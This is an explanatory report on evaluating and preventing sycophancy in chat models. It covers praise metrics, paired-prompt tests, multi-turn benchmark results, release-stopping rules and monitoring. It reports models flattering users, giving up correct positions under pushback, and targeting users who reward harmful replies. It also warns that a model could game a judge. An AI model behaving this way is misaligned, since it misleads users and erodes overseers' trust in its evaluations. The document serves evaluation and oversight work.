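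Longer conversations need separate measures. According to *No Matter Who You Are* (2026), SYCON Bench counts how many turns a model lasts before it first changes its position, and how often it changes afterwards. For personal advice, ELEPHANT scores whether a model validates the user, avoids clear guidance, and accepts the user's framing. Pulipaka and colleagues object that ELEPHANT can count deserved sympathy as a failure, so a team that uses it should report the three scores separately.

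### Measuring excessive praise

Until recently, developers had no good test for excessive praise. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, introduced a measure called SyPr, which compares the praise in a reply with the amount that the situation warrants. A language model first finds each sentence that praises the user, the user's effort or the result, and rates its strength from 0 to 1. Adding up the ratings for one of these targets gives the observed praise P. The warranted praise is

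W = a × σ(b + c × (V − E)).

V is the quality of the user's contribution and E the quality expected from this user, both between 0 and 1. The logistic function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and a, b and c are constants fitted to human judgments. The excess is P − W, or zero if P is smaller than W. The final score is a weighted sum of the excesses for the three targets.

For example, with a = 2, b = −2 and c = 4, a child and an engineer who both solve a simple sum each have V = 1. W is 1.54 for the child, whose E is 0.2, and 0.28 for the engineer, whose E is 0.95. One unit of praise is therefore fine for the child but excessive by 0.72 for the engineer.

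Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 replies. The team fitted SyPr's constants to some of these and tested it on the rest. SyPr scored a reply with excessive praise above one without it 92% of the time, compared with 70% for a GPT-5.4 judge that saw the whole conversation. When the labels came from two experienced American schoolteachers with no training in the method, the figures were 84% and 70%.

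All four models tested gave far more unearned praise on subjects without a clear right answer. GPT-5.4 praised excessively in 53.9% of its replies about moral reasoning and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 41.9%, but Sonnet did so in only 1.3% of its replies on economics problems. The excess praise mostly described ordinary contributions as unusually insightful. The models also adjusted their praise too little to how much was warranted. From the tenth of GPT-5.4's conversations that warranted the least praise to the tenth that warranted the most, the warranted level rose from 0.04 to 8.12, but the model's actual praise rose only from 0.43 to 1.87.

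The overall rates are less reliable for ranking the models. The paper reports 15.1% for GPT-5.4 and 12.0% for Sonnet, but human annotators found slightly more excessive praise in Sonnet's replies (18.6%) than in GPT-5.4's (17.0%). GPT-5.4's overall rate also doesn't match the paper's breakdown. Half of the test prompts ended with "What do you think?" and half didn't. GPT-5.4's rates for the two halves were 15.2% and 7.1%, which average 11.2%. For the other three models, the average of the two halves matches the overall rate.

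Vennemeyer and colleagues stress that the appropriate amount of praise varies by culture and setting, so a developer should refit the constants for its own product. A model that never praises anyone also gets a perfect SyPr score, so the metric needs to be paired with its counterpart in the table above, which would show whether excellent work still gets credit.

### Changing only the user's stated view

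On questions with no correct answer, a model may agree with a user honestly. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses a common test of opinions in philosophy, politics and language research. The user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports. The score is the share of answers that match the user's view. If users were evenly divided, a model that always took the same side would still match half of them.

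Paired prompts separate the user's influence from honest agreement. The team writes each prompt twice, changing only the user's stated view, and compares the answers. Suppose a model supports a policy for 90% of users who favour it and 60% of those who oppose it. Its answers match the user's view 65% of the time, which is hard to interpret, but the difference between 90% and 60% shows that the user's view changed 30% of the answers, or more if some changed in the opposite direction.

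Pairing also makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose a model endorses 300 of 1,000 false claims when the user believes them and 270 when the user doubts them. If the two sets of claims are unrelated, the difference of three percentage points has a standard error of 2.0 points and could easily be chance. But if the claims are the same, and the model endorses 50 of them only when the user believes them and 20 only when the user doubts them, the standard error falls to 0.8 points.

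The two prompts should match in length, tone and placement of the opinion. Since chat models don't always give the same answer twice, the team should sample several replies to each prompt.

### Splitting the results by user

An average can look fine while the model harms a small group, as in the experiment where a model learned to target the 2% of users who rewarded harmful replies. The team should therefore break down every test result by users' memory notes, age and level of distress, and by the subject of the conversation. OpenAI was unsure what memory had contributed to the model's sycophancy in April 2025. Running the same prompts with no memory, a short history and a long history would help show memory's effect on a new model.

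If a model fails in 1% of conversations with a particular group, 300 conversations with that group give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the group makes up 2% of users, getting those 300 by sampling all traffic at random would take about 15,000 conversations, so it is more efficient to build a test for the group directly. If a team tests 20 groups, none has a real problem, and each comparison has a 5% false-alarm rate, one group on average will still look bad by chance. The team should repeat the test with new prompts for any group that looks bad before drawing conclusions.

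### Results for models of late 2026

Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight models in September 2026 with FIGS, a set of 500 scenarios in which a simulated user sends five messages and reacts to the model's replies. Of these scenarios, 390 tested whether the model kept to the evidence and praised in proportion, and the other 110 tested whether it accurately acknowledged the user's feelings and choices. An automated judge scored each conversation from 1 to 4, and any score above 1 counted as a failure.

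With an ordinary system prompt, sycophantic failure rates ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and five of the eight models failed about half the time or more. Of the failures the judge cited, 94% came after the first reply, so a test that stopped there would have missed them. Grok was the least sycophantic model but also the coldest. It failed 26.4% of the tests of acknowledgement, while no other model failed more than 5.5%.

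The researchers also tried a prompt that put accuracy first and, on four of the models, a second prompt that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth.

| Model | Prompt | Sycophantic failures | Failures to acknowledge the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Accuracy and warmth | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |
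| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% |

The third prompt looks like the best compromise, but the researchers tuned it by hand on the same rules used to score it. The failure rates are also much higher than in ordinary use because the scenarios are deliberately difficult. The team wrote two versions of each scenario and, when a DeepSeek model failed only one, kept the one it failed. No model failed the rule about changing its mind when the user produced new evidence. Current models may do this well, or the scenarios may have made it too easy, so developers still need a separate test of valid corrections.

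Developers' own reports are more favourable but harder to compare. Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5 as markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, and also tracks "wet blanket" responses, the opposite fault. But Sonnet 5 still readily adopted users' suggestions in the study of in-context updating. OpenAI has moved emotional reliance from research into its release tests. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) lists emotional reliance as a new test set, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports better results than GPT-5.6 Sol's on emotional reliance among users under 18.

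Press accounts of two further studies suggest that the problem remains widespread. BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) reports a finding by UNESCO and University College London that popular models quickly abandon established scientific facts when users push back. Gubailovsky, in the Russian magazine TechInsider, describes a Stanford study of how known weaknesses of language models change over time. Nearly half of the weaknesses had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but the tendency to agree with users was one of three that had grown worse.

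### A rule for stopping a release

After the failed GPT-4o update in April, OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect measurements or testers' judgments and A/B results looked good. This policy would have allowed the company to stop the April update, but it leaves open how much evidence is enough.

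A team can settle that by setting limits in advance, as in a weight sweep, and allowing for chance when it applies them. Suppose the limit is a rise of two percentage points in agreement with false claims, and the team measures a rise of one point with a standard error of 0.8. The true rise could plausibly be 2.3 points, so the release should wait. With four times as many prompts, the standard error would be 0.4, and the same one-point rise would pass. The team should also set a limit on coldness. Breaking any limit should block the release, whatever the A/B test result.

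Testers' doubts need a different rule because they aren't numerical. If several testers independently think a model seems off, someone should read their conversations, work out what bothers them, and turn it into a test. In April 2025, the test might have been to give the old and new versions the same bad plans and compare how often each endorsed them. OpenAI also planned an optional "alpha" phase for interested users to try a model early. These volunteers can describe problems that staff overlook, but they may be unusually enthusiastic, so their average rating is weak evidence of what other users will think.

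The more candidates developers test, the more likely a bad one is to pass any limit by luck. If a bad model has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 equally bad candidates passes is 64%. The final check should therefore use prompts that nobody has used for training or for choosing between candidates. Pulipaka and colleagues similarly ask developers not to train on FIGS, because a model could learn to satisfy the judge without becoming more honest. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on GPT-5's release, welcomes the reduction in blatant flattery but warns that training against it could eventually leave flattery too subtle for users to notice.

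### Monitoring and rollback

Release tests can't cover everything that changes in a live product. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, a router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, and the company kept training the router on signals that included which replies users preferred. Suppose one model is sycophantic in 5% of replies and the other in 15%. If the router goes from splitting conversations evenly to sending 80% of them to the second model, the overall rate rises from 10% to 13%, even though neither model has changed.

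A developer should keep grading a random sample of live conversations and rerun a fixed set of prompts through the whole product, with its current system prompt and memory. Leaving a small random group of users on the previous version for a few weeks also helps, for comparison. Praise might rise in exam season because more students submit essays, but it would rise in both groups. OpenAI now monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever the released model uses tools, but that wouldn't cover a chat in which the model overpraises a poem without using tools.

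Releasing a model in stages limits the damage if it turns out to be sycophantic. With 500 million weekly users, a first stage of 1% reaches about 5 million people. The developer should move to the next stage only if the sycophancy measures stay within their limits.

If they don't, a change to the system prompt can help within hours, as OpenAI found on the Sunday night. The FIGS results support this as a stopgap, but they are also a reason to check that the hastily written instruction hasn't made the model cold. Meanwhile, the developer can prepare the full rollback, which is faster if the previous version is still running for the comparison group.

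After the developer restores the old model, the stored data will still include users' ratings of the withdrawn model's flattering replies, and its conversations may later be used as training examples. The developer should label all stored data with the version that produced it and keep the withdrawn version's data out of later training. Otherwise, the flattery could return, as the goblins did.

### Staff targets and company incentives

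A stopping rule is unlikely to work if the people who apply it lose money by doing so. Nguyen, Meyer and Levine (Georgetown Law, 2025) recommend separating revenue decisions from decisions about model safety. They would tie the performance targets of staff and executives to safety as well as growth, and stop rewarding executives for sycophantic design that keeps users coming back. Companies would also publish who approved each release, log incidents publicly, submit to independent audits, and recall a product if they could not stop dangerous sycophancy.

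OpenAI describes the April decision only as something "we" decided. Naming who approved a release would address this one weakness. A named person who overrides the testers would have to explain why. The proposals also call for controlled experiments on whether long memory increases sycophancy, and for publishing the results. This would give outsiders the evidence that OpenAI lacked in 2025.

These measures may conflict with how companies make money, so Nguyen and colleagues expect few to adopt them voluntarily and also address the proposals to regulators. They offer no evidence yet that the measures reduce sycophancy. Paying staff for a low sycophancy score could also backfire, since a team that chooses its own test can improve its score by choosing an easier one. An outside auditor could choose the prompts instead and keep them secret until the model is final. The company could also stop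 setting engagement targets for anyone who decides on a release, so that blocking a popular but sycophantic model does not count against them.
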